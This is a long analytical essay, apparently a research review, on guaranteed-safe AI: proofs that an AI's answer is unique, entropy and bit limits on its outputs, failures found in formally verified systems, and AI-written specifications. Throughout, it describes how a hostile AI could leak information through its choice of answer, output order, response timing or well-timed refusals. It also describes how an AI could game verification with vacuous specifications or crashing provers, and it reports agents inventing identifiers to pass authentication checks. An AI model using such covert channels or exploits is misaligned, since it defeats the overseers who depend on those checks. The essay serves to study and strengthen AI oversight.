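Most tasks have several acceptable answers, so engineers would need a tie-breaking rule. For example, an operating theatre might have four one-hour operations, A, B, C and D, to fit into slots starting at 9, 10, 11 and 12 o'clock. The patient for A arrives at 11 and the surgeon for D leaves at 11, so A must take one of the last two slots and D one of the first two. B and C can fill the remaining slots in either order. This allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 schedules, so the choice among them can carry 3 bits of information.

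The engineers now add a rule: of the schedules that pass, use the one that comes first in alphabetical order. The answer is BDAC. Proving that BDAC meets the original specification takes two checks, one for A and one for D. Proving that it is also the first such schedule means ruling out the ten orders that come before it:

- Six orders start with A, whose patient hasn't arrived by 9.
- Two start with BA, and the patient hasn't arrived by 10 either.
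- Two start with BC, which leaves D until after its surgeon has gone.

With 20 operations, a proof of correctness still needs only a few checks per operation, but a proof of uniqueness may have to exclude a large share of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A good argument can exclude many orders at once, as the three steps above do. But no known kind of proof always stays short when operations have different lengths, arrival times and deadlines. An honest system will then have to decline more often, which makes it harder to spot one that declines for its own reasons.

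People also have to fix the rule before the system sees the day's operations, because otherwise whoever picks the rule can pick the schedule. A fixed rule may still be unfair. If the letters come from patients' surnames, people called Adams will tend to go first. A lottery run by the hospital would avoid this, but the hospital would need a complete list of the schedules that pass. The system could influence the draw by leaving some off the list, so it would have to prove that the other 16 orders fail.

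Breaking ties by cost can make the result worse. In the haulage example, the cheapest of the 1,000 verified plans skips the valve check. The system could prove that this plan is correct and uniquely cheapest, and the company would receive it every time. A uniqueness proof prevents the AI from choosing among plans, but the specification and the tie-breaking rule then determine the plan, including any harm they permit.

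The answer's format can also convey information. A file could list the ten theatres in any of 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone could carry nearly 22 bits, more than twice as many as the choice of schedule. A standard format removes this freedom. The gatekeeper should also check the proof without passing it on, since the system could convey information through its choice among many valid proofs.

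### Limiting entropy

Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests an upper limit on the entropy of the system's choice. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the system picks answer i. If it picks each of the 1,024 schedules with equal probability, the entropy is 10 bits. If it picks one standard schedule 99% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, the entropy is about 0.18 bits.

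This figure is an average, so we can infer little from it about any one day. The system would depart from the standard schedule three or four times a year, and on those days it could still pick any of the other 1,023 schedules. A hostile system could save these departures for the days when they would do the most damage.

Entropy also fails to measure favouritism. A system that always put insured patients first would be perfectly predictable, so its entropy would be zero. To detect this, engineers could measure how far its choices depart from a neutral standard, such as equal chances for every schedule. The usual measure is relative entropy:

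D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the probability under the neutral standard. Always picking the same schedule gives a D of 10 bits. But even a limit of 1 bit would let the system pick one particular schedule about 16% of the time, compared with 0.1% under equal chances.

A verifier can't determine these probabilities from a single answer. It would need a proof about the process that generates the answers, including its source of randomness. A limit on the number of answers that pass is simpler and holds for every reply, not just on average. Such a limit is easy to prove in the ten-theatre example because each theatre has two options, but getting the number down to three or four could take nearly as much work as proving uniqueness.

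These problems are far from solved for AI outputs in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists it as an open problem whether researchers can use theory to limit how much information AI systems encode in their outputs.

### What the one-bit limit leaves out

The limit applies to the AI's choice of answer, not to the answer's length or importance. A unique answer could still be a thousand-page design.

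Verification covers only the answer itself. A commenter on Ammann's post points out that the system might also convey information through how long it takes or how much energy it uses. If staff can see which second of an hour an answer arrives in, the 3,600 possible times could carry almost 12 bits. Operators can prevent this by releasing answers only at a set time and treating any that aren't ready as refusals, but every answer then takes as long as the slowest one allowed. They could similarly hold energy use constant. The commenter adds that researchers who examine the system's internal workings also receive information from it that bypasses the gatekeeper.

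Bits also add up across replies. Twenty one-bit replies allow more than a million different sequences, and 10,000 could carry as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, or about 200 words. Operators can reduce this total by withdrawing a system that declines too often. If it declines 1% of the time, 10,000 replies can carry only about 800 bits, or 100 characters.

A single refusal can still do harm. If the hospital gets no schedule on the morning after a train crash, its staff have to write one by hand while patients wait. A hostile system that could refuse only once a year might choose that morning.

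A true answer can be harmful as well. Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank could repay its customers if a third of them withdrew their money this week, and the accounts prove that it could not. If the news gets out, customers may rush to withdraw their money and the bank may collapse. The AI had no choice about what the answer was, so limiting its choices would not prevent this harm. To rule it out, the world model would have to describe how people react to what they learn.

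### How many bits can a person safely receive?

Ammann says guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly, partly because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. The commenter who asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology strongly expects that the approach won't handle such systems unless it amounts to not building them, or to using them only where people can prove soundness and uniqueness. If it's the latter, the commenter wants an estimate of how much economically valuable work those uses cover.

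The commenter who raised response times suggests answering the question about psychology by assuming that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than N bits. If each use of the system conveys at most one bit, people only have to stop before the total reaches N. This would be a sound overapproximation if the assumption were true, since it allows for any reaction to N or more bits and rules out only harmful reactions to fewer. It would also require no detailed theory of the mind.

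The assumption needs evidence, and the commenter acknowledges that nobody knows a good value for N. The value probably depends on time, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. A single limit may also have to cover several systems. A hundred copies with 10 bits each could deliver 1,000 bits if they coordinated, so the commenter would give each its own allowance only with a proof that they can't coordinate. Drugs and diseases also affect the mind and would need separate safety proofs.

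The commenter suggests starting with a few bits and using them to find higher safe limits. For a very small N, experimenters could test every possible message. Ten yes-or-no replies can form 1,024 sequences. If 300 volunteers saw one sequence and none reacted harmfully, the experimenters could be about 95% confident that it harms fewer than 1% of similar people. Doing this for every sequence would take 307,200 trials. With 30 replies there are more than a billion sequences, so the experimenters could test only a sample, and a capable system might find a harmful sequence they had not tested. Testing the sequences that today's AI systems consider most persuasive would not show that the limit is safe either, because a more capable system might use the same number of bits more persuasively.

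The trials would also have to resemble the real setting, because the effect of a bit depends on what people have agreed to do with it. If officers have agreed to launch missiles when a warning system answers yes, one bit is enough to cause a catastrophe. This needn't involve any psychological manipulation, so the harm could happen even if the assumption about N is true. A cap on bits would therefore also require limits on how people act on the answers.

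The cap would be very restrictive for ordinary language. If a letter has 100 places where either of two words would work, it has 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable versions, and the choice among them can carry 100 bits. Someone with a lifetime allowance of 1,000 bits could read about ten such letters. This doesn't contradict the proposal, since Ammann already regards chatbots as a poor fit for guaranteed-safe AI, but it supports the commenter's suspicion that safety would come mainly from restricting what people use these systems for.

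Ammann says that areas suitable for guaranteed-safe AI are more common than people might think, but doesn't estimate what share of work they cover. Limiting AI to tasks with a unique, provable answer would leave less work than that, because the condition is stricter. A sum or a sorted list meets it, as does the shortest route between two towns if there is a rule for ties.

Software is much harder to narrow to one acceptable answer, because infinitely many programs can do the same job. Engineers could ask for the shortest program and break ties alphabetically, but no general method can prove that a program is the shortest that works. They could instead keep the program inside the gatekeeper and release only its outputs, so that programs with identical outputs count as one answer. This doesn't help when acceptable programs behave differently, as two good route planners might. People often want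 an AI to propose a bridge design or business plan they hadn't thought of, but writing a specification tight enough to leave one answer requires them to make most of the design decisions themselves.

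## Failures found in formally verified systems

Engineers have been building formally verified software for decades, so researchers can study how it fails. A proof about a program relies on a specification, assumptions about the computer and the surrounding software, and the tools that check the proof. Engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, because a mistake in any of them can undermine a valid proof. Researchers who have searched verified systems for faults have found most in these parts and very few in the code the proofs cover.

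### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which have to stay consistent even if some of them crash. The developers had proved that the servers correctly follow a protocol for doing this. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

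| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries that connect the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Tools that run the verifier | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

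The 11 bugs in the first row came from false assumptions. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data. One of Verdi's crashes even occurred in code generated from verified code. When a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests tried to catch up, a function ran out of memory, a possibility the proof did not cover.

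IronFleet's servers discard duplicate requests, so that a request to add 1 to a counter takes effect only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves. Users who expected the servers to do it would have gotten a wrong total from the altered program, even though its proof was valid.

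A bug in IronFleet's build tool made it stop reading the verifier's output at the line giving the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. Because IronFleet shipped with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, the tool could approve any program, including one that asserted a false statement.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. The totals are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. The three verified prototypes are also a small sample. But finding no protocol bugs in them after a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked for what they covered.

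### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run. A compiler bug can make a correct program behave wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers over three years.

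One of the 11 compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The tests found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover. In one case, it treated −1 as a large positive number and so got a simple comparison wrong. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that stage.

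Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction stores a number in 16 bits, so the number must be between −32,768 and 32,767. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction containing −44,432. This did no damage because the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction. The tests also found a few crashes.

Many of the bugs in the other compilers were in the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, but Yang and colleagues found none in that stage of CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors, despite using about six years of processor time. Their random programs did not include decimal arithmetic, text strings or several other common features, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles them.

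### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) reports that He, Sundararajan, Datta, Derek and Mitchell formally analysed this handshake in 2005. They concluded that the key stays secret and that the device and the router can each be sure of the other's identity. Other researchers had proved the encryption itself secure, as long as the device never reused a number, called a nonce, with the same key.

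The key and the nonce together produce a stream of random-looking bits, k, which the device combines with its message. If it uses the same nonce for messages m₁ and m₂, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted versions, c₁ and c₂:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The operation ⊕ compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Since k cancels out, anyone who can guess one message can work out the other.

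*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could force a Wi-Fi device to reset its nonce. If the attacker blocks the device's reply to the router's third handshake message, the router sends that message again. The device, which has already installed the key, then reinstalls it and resets the nonce to zero. Vanhoef had noticed the problem while rereading an operating system's Wi-Fi code.

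The attack does not contradict the 2005 analysis, because the attacker never learns the key. In a talk also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) explained that researchers had proved the handshake and the encryption secure separately, but not in combination. The encryption proof assumed unique nonces, and nobody had shown that the handshake would keep them unique.

The first repairs also failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed one countermeasure, and IEEE, the body that publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, the two researchers found variants of the attack that bypassed both. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem, except that people, rather than an AI, searched for the workaround.

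Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first formal model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks (*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, 2020). The model covers the handshake and other parts of the standard, such as a sleep mode, that can affect when a device installs a key. They proved that, in this model, certain later countermeasures block the known attacks and a much larger class of attacks.

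A separate analysis, *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020), found that versions of the protocol open to the 2017 attack satisfied every security property listed in the standard. The fault was partly a specification gap, and adding one more property exposed it. Even a complete specification would not have covered every device. Android 6 phones, for example, installed an all-zero key when they received the third handshake message again. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, published by the formal methods company Galois, lists differences between real products and the verified model as a separate concern.

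### seL4 and HACMS

To answer critics of guaranteed-safe AI, Ammann cites two successes. One is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with each other). In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires.

The developers also published the original proof's assumptions, which were that the compiler, a small amount of low-level code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Yang and colleagues warned that a faulty compiler could undermine the result. For some processors, the developers later removed the compiler assumption by proving that the compiled instructions match the C code. Stating assumptions is useful in practice because engineers can then work on removing them.

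Ammann's other example is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in the 2010s. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components in the helicopter. DARPA then hired a red team, experts who try to break into a system. The red team started with access to part of the helicopter's computer system, but in six weeks it could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight. Much of the software remained unverified, so the engineers relied on the verified components to contain any damage.

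*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that HACMS established the feasibility of using formal methods "to eliminate all exploitable bugs". But a red team's failure to hack the helicopter in six weeks shows only that any remaining bugs were hard to find. The exercise is still more relevant to AI than random testing, because the red team deliberately looked for what the proofs had missed. The specification was also fairly narrow, since it covered who could control the helicopter but not whether its mission would harm anyone.

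### Faults and leaks in hardware

A proof about software normally assumes that the computer's memory keeps whatever the program stores there. In 2014, researchers showed that this assumption was false for most of the memory modules they tested. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells could disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and change their contents, an effect called Rowhammer. A program could therefore alter data that it had no permission to touch. The software proof would remain valid, but it would not apply to computers whose memory had this fault.

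Hardware can also leak information while computing correct results. Modern processors save time by starting instructions before determining whether the program needs them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but some data may remain in a small, fast memory called a cache. Another program can detect this by timing its own access to memory. In 2018, researchers revealed two groups of attacks based on this effect, Meltdown and Spectre, which affected most computers then in use. A model that records the results of instructions but not their timing cannot represent such a leak.

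To deal with hardware faults, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building machines from simple modules, each with a proof based on physics that it behaves as specified. Sensors inside a module would detect tampering and erase the module's secret keys, so it could no longer pass as genuine.

Such proofs could rule out effects like Rowhammer if the physical model includes disturbance between neighbouring cells. Chip designers already knew about that kind of disturbance, but a model that treats each cell separately would still miss it. Similarly, a tamper-detecting wire mesh can detect someone drilling into the case, but not someone outside it measuring the module's power use. Engineers therefore have to list the ways a module can affect its surroundings, and the proof covers only those on the list. The list should be far shorter for a memory module than for a hospital or a river, which makes this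 one of the more plausible uses of proofs about the physical world.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches it. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a machine has the wires and transistors described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. Checking might mean taking the machine apart. Customers who use an AI system over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that any guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

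Ammann's reply is to use cryptographic authentication, possibly built into AI chips through a proposal called flexHEG. One common method, known as remote attestation, works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the program.
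3. A customer sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash.
4. The customer checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with the one on the proof certificate.

This is a good answer for software, including software on a remote computer. The customer also needs to know that the replies come from the same chip, because a company could otherwise sign the hash on a verified machine and answer questions on a different one. The chip can prevent this by also signing a key for the connection.

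It is a much weaker answer for hardware. A chip with a faulty transistor could produce the same signature as a sound one, and a chip with a back door could be designed to. Anyone who extracted the signing key could imitate the chip on any machine. Ammann concedes that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Tamper sensors would help after the chip left the factory, but not if somebody had changed the design earlier.

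Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips. This would help catch ordinary manufacturing faults, but it would offer little protection against someone who altered a single chip and made sure it reached a particular customer.

### Accidental bugs and deliberate searches

People and random tests found nearly all of these faults, and none of the programs was trying to exploit a weakness in its own proof. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate a property its developers meant to prove only if the code has a bug and a mistake in the specification or verifier hides it. For example, IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to discard duplicate requests, but its programmers had written the code to do so anyway.

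Suppose a specification has a 1% chance of omitting any given safeguard that a system needs, and programmers independently have a 1% chance of forgetting it. The chance that both miss it is 1 in 10,000, so a system that needs 200 safeguards has about a 2% chance of lacking at least one. Now suppose an AI system writes the code to run as fast as possible, and every safeguard slows the program down. The AI will tend to leave out any safeguard that the specification omits, which raises the chance that at least one is missing to about 87%. The proof is still valid, but programmers' good habits no longer compensate for gaps in the specification.

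An experiment with IronFleet suggests that such a search can be easy. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disabled random pieces of code in functions they had chosen, then reran the verifier. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third to find a change that removed the protection against duplicates and still passed verification. These numbers are small for a computer, and an AI system could learn from its failed attempts, which this tool did not do.

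Faults in verification tools would also matter more if AI systems wrote the programs. IronFleet's build tool could report success when the prover ran out of memory and crashed. Human programmers would trigger this bug only by accident, but an AI system rewarded for passing verification might learn to submit programs that exhaust the memory, particularly if it also wrote the proofs.

The absence of bugs in the verified protocols is more encouraging for guaranteed-safe AI, because a sound proof holds for every input its assumptions allow, including unusual ones an optimiser might choose. But the code and specifications in which Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. A world model for a dam or a hospital would make many more assumptions, and engineers could not test most of them by running a program.

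## When AI systems write the specifications and proofs

Engineers wrote the proofs for systems like seL4 and CompCert largely by hand, which takes much expert time. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI expect AI systems to take over most of this work and to draft many of the specifications and world models. Proofs would then require much less expert time. But a proof is useful only if the statement it proves is the one people wanted, and an AI may have written that statement too.

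### What a proof checker can settle

Checking a finished proof is routine, even though finding one can require an enormous search. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq break each proof into small steps and pass them to a kernel, a small program that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the kernel works and the axioms are true, then the theorem is true, and nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

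In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI to "reward hack" than a set of tests. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected answers, but a proof has to cover every input.

The kernel can't tell whether the theorem says what anyone meant, though. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification is

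result[i] ≤ result[j] for all positions i < j.

A one-line program that returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition can't fail, and the proof is valid for every input. The guarantee is vacuous because the proof rules out nothing that matters. To fix the specification, the engineer has to require that the result contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

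A guarantee can also be vacuous because assumptions in the world model contradict each other. A safety guarantee has to hold for everything the world model allows. A model with contradictory assumptions allows nothing, so the guarantee holds for any policy and any specification. The contradiction could be hard to see in a model with thousands of lines.

An AI rewarded for producing verified programs has several shortcuts. It can weaken the theorem, add a convenient assumption, or exploit a bug in the software around the proof-checking kernel, such as the one that made IronFleet's build tool report success after the prover had crashed. Verification languages have commands for assuming a statement without proof, which are useful while a proof is unfinished. A gatekeeper can block the first two shortcuts by fixing the theorem and the permitted axioms before the AI starts, but somebody still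 has to write a theorem that correctly states what the program should do.

### From plain language to formulas

AI systems are much better at writing formulas that a computer can read than formulas with the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Their main evidence about meaning comes from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language by comparing the results with correct versions. GPT-4o wrote valid code for 96.1% of the problems, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

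GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash to write logical specifications for short programming tasks, and tested Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the outputs of a working program and rejected those of every buggy variant they tried.

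On HumanEval+, a set of fairly simple tasks, 18% to 42% of the specifications that a solver could read were correct, depending on the model. On LiveCodeBench, which uses harder competition problems, 9% to 28% were correct. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest score on both, and Qwen with reasoning had the highest. These figures treat a specification as incorrect if the solver ran out of time on any correct output. A more lenient count gives 21–49% on HumanEval+ and 9–32% on LiveCodeBench.

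Both models are small and fast, and the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better. However, a specification can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong. Language models can write working programs for most HumanEval+ tasks, so on these tasks, writing a precise logical specification seems to be harder for them than writing the program.

The notation is only part of the difficulty. Dai and colleagues cite Richter and Wehrheim, who in 2025 had GPT-5 write specifications for HumanEval tasks in Python, a language it knows well. Of the specifications that did not wrongly reject a correct program, only 39.5% caught every buggy variant.

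One HumanEval task shows how such errors arise. The program should return the largest position at which a number in a list is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The most common of Qwen's 30 drafts amounted to

r = −1, or r is the largest such position.

This specification accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts −1 for every list. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the correct answer is 1, since 0 is smaller than 6 and positions are numbered from zero. A buggy program that never checks position 1 returns −1 and still meets the specification. Eight of the 30 drafts had this error, and only five were correct.

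Once a formal statement exists, AI systems are much better at proving it. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a 2026 system for the verification language Dafny, produced correct proofs for 86% of the DafnyBench benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, such as linked lists and hash maps. Neither result shows that the formal statements matched what users wanted.

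### A safety rule with nothing to check

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, found a vacuous safety rule in a pipeline designed to prevent such rules. They wanted to verify PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their proof assumes the AI may choose any of four types of action, and shows that the framework allows an action only if it follows the rules. For instance, the agent may read files only in its workspace and use only approved tools. The guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's goals, as long as all its actions go through the verified interface.

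Two versions of Claude wrote the specification, the model and the proof. Moon and Varshney took several precautions. The step that wrote the safety rules normally saw only a description of the interface and a template, because an AI that saw the program might simply describe what the program already did, including its mistakes. Later steps could repair the proof but not the main theorem. Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final verification:

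- The code had to be valid Dafny.
- A version of the proof with most of its content removed had to fail.
- A version with a plausible modelling mistake had to fail.

The pipeline was tested on two agents, with and without the restriction on what the AI could see. The template suited the first agent, which read files, but had no field for some of the data used by the second, which looked up documents before answering. With the restriction, the AI used another field as a substitute, but without it, the AI detected the mismatch and left the field empty.

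A rule such as "every entry in this field is permitted" is automatically true when the field has no entries. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, even though nothing was monitoring the actions the rule should have covered. The checks missed this because they tested whether the proof depended on the right structure, not whether each safety rule applied to anything.

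Nothing suggests that the model was trying to cheat, and two agents are a small sample. But an AI that benefited from a weak rule could get the same result on purpose. Current models sometimes find ways around a check to finish a task. In the τ-Bench study of filters for language-model agents, some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

An AI can exploit a loophole in a specification more easily if it can choose among drafts. In the HumanEval example, 8 of the 30 drafts had the loophole that allowed −1 for any list. If an AI could write ten such drafts and submit whichever was easiest to satisfy, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one had the loophole. One precaution is to settle the specification before anyone writes the program, so that the AI can't weaken it later to suit its code. Moon and Varshney describe a system, ATLAS, that does this.

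### Testing a specification

Engineers can test a specification before there is any program to verify. Lahiri describes a method that starts with inputs and their correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. The share of altered outputs rejected measures how strict the specification is.

For the input [3, 1, 2], the faulty sorting specification accepts the correct output, [1, 2, 3], and rejects [1, 3, 2], which is out of order. But it also accepts [1, 2], [1, 2, 4] and the empty list, so it rejects only one of these four incorrect outputs. With the added requirement that the output keep the same elements as the input, it rejects all four.

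This kind of testing has found mistakes that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which required every element of the result to be in both lists and banned duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it never requires the shared elements to appear in the result. Lahiri reports that, across the evaluation, automated testing found three specifications that reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

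The method works only if the altered outputs resemble mistakes that matter. If an engineer checks a sorting specification only against wrongly ordered lists, the tests won't show whether it rejects an empty list. Specifications that refer to "all" or "some" members of a large set can also be hard to evaluate, because a computer can't run them like ordinary code. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) therefore turns each test into a small theorem to prove. According to the paper, a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one is ambiguous because the prover may not have been good enough.

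Mutation testing means introducing a deliberate mistake and confirming that the verifier detects it. Moon and Varshney used it for two of their checks, and their experience suggests applying it to each safety rule separately. They also propose checking that every rule has something to apply to in at least one state the system can reach. For the water tank, engineers could use the verifier to search for a policy that overheats the water. If the model contains no such policy, either the tank is safe whatever the controller does, or the model is missing something.

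These checks take little effort and would have caught both the empty list and the empty field. They would not reveal that the tank's specification omits the stream, because the temperature rule works. To find that gap, someone would need to supply an example of a bad outcome involving the stream.

### Comparing independent drafts

Often nobody has a list of correct and incorrect outputs, so researchers have tried comparing several drafts by the same AI. One method, voting, uses a solver to group logically equivalent drafts and picks the largest group. Another, the round trip, has the AI translate a formula into ordinary language and back, and keeps the original only if the two formulas are equivalent.

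Both methods can fail when drafts share a mistake. In the HumanEval example, voting would choose the faulty specification by eight votes to five. Dai and colleagues therefore have the AI write each specification in two notations. A program builds the notations from pieces of the AI's first drafts, so that the same formula has a different structure in each. A specification passes only if a solver proves that versions in the two notations are equivalent.

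The table shows their results, averaged over the three model settings. "Correct" is the share of accepted specifications that passed all the tests, and "coverage" is the share of tasks for which the method accepted at least one specification.

| Method | Correct, HumanEval+ | Correct, LiveCodeBench | Coverage, HumanEval+ | Coverage, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 32% | 19% | – | – |
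| Round trip | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Voting | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Two notations | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

The first drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting and round trips accepted at least one specification for far more tasks than that, so they must often have accepted only wrong ones. The two-notation method was stricter, which is usually better for a check meant to filter out wrong specifications. However, it covered only about 15 of the 175 LiveCodeBench tasks, so the 57% figure is based on very few cases.

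Some of the remaining errors were less dangerous because they may block a good program but are less likely to let a bad one through. On LiveCodeBench, every Qwen specification that passed the two-notation check and accepted all the correct outputs also rejected all the buggy programs. The other specifications that passed the check either rejected a correct output or left the solver undecided.

Using different notations didn't make the drafts' errors independent. When two drafts in the same notation were both wrong, they made the same mistake about 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% of the time on LiveCodeBench. With different notations, these rates fell to 22% and 6%. Using several different AI models might help more, but Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different models also tend to make the same errors. If every draft omits the stream, comparing the drafts won't reveal the omission.

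### Asking people about examples

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right. The capture-the-flag experiment, in which people judged temporal-logic specifications correctly 45% of the time, suggests that showing users the formula isn't enough. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, shows them examples instead. It generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which outputs are right.

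Suppose a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. If the user rejects the test, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-generated code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. TiCoder also made the task less mentally demanding.

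This study is the best evidence so far that reviewers should judge concrete cases, but it was small, used short benchmark tasks, and had developers judge programs, not safety specifications. Users also need to know the right answer when they see the example. That is easy for duplicates in a list, but few people could look at a proposed DNA sequence and say whether it was harmful.

Comparing drafts can help find good questions for the user. One HumanEval task is to check whether the second of two words, or any rotation of its letters, appears within the first, but its description doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. Eight of Qwen's ten drafts in one notation required "false" in that case, while all ten in the other notation required "true". Either reading is reasonable, so a user has to choose. A majority vote among the original drafts would have hidden the question, because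 most of them required "true".

### Will cheaper proofs be enough?

ARIA expects AI to make formal modelling and proof far cheaper, and has based much of its programme on this. In 2025, it cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI development because Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default". It later moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) similarly expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

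If AI systems write the specifications and proofs, people will mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's 2026 thesis proposes tools to help them, including some that draw out what stakeholders want and others that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The tools are meant to let a small team audit the work of a large group of AI agents.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the main difficulty is getting accurate models and data, and better proof search would help little with either. Suppose a verification project takes 100 days. If proofs take 70 of those days, instant proofs would cut the project to 30 days, but if modelling and specification take 95, the project would still take 95.

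For software, the evidence favours ARIA's position. AI systems already find many proofs that would once have taken experts a long time, and a description of what a program should do can often be much shorter than the program. AI can also help with the specification when a precise written standard exists. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions and then into verified programs for reading those formats.

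Dickson has the stronger case when the specification describes the physical world. An AI might write a detailed model of a dam in minutes, but somebody still has to find out whether the old gate sticks and what is in the sediment. The methods for testing specifications are also weaker there. Programming benchmarks come with working programs and hundreds of known bugs, but nobody has a complete set of correct and incorrect outcomes for a city's water supply.

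If AI makes proofs easier to produce, people may also have more to check. Suppose an AI produces a verified plan that depends on 2,000 assumptions, of which 1% are wrong in a way that matters. If reviewers can check 50 assumptions a day, the review takes 40 working days, even if the AI found the proof in a minute. If they catch 90% of the 20 errors, they will miss two, and an optimiser may need to exploit only one.

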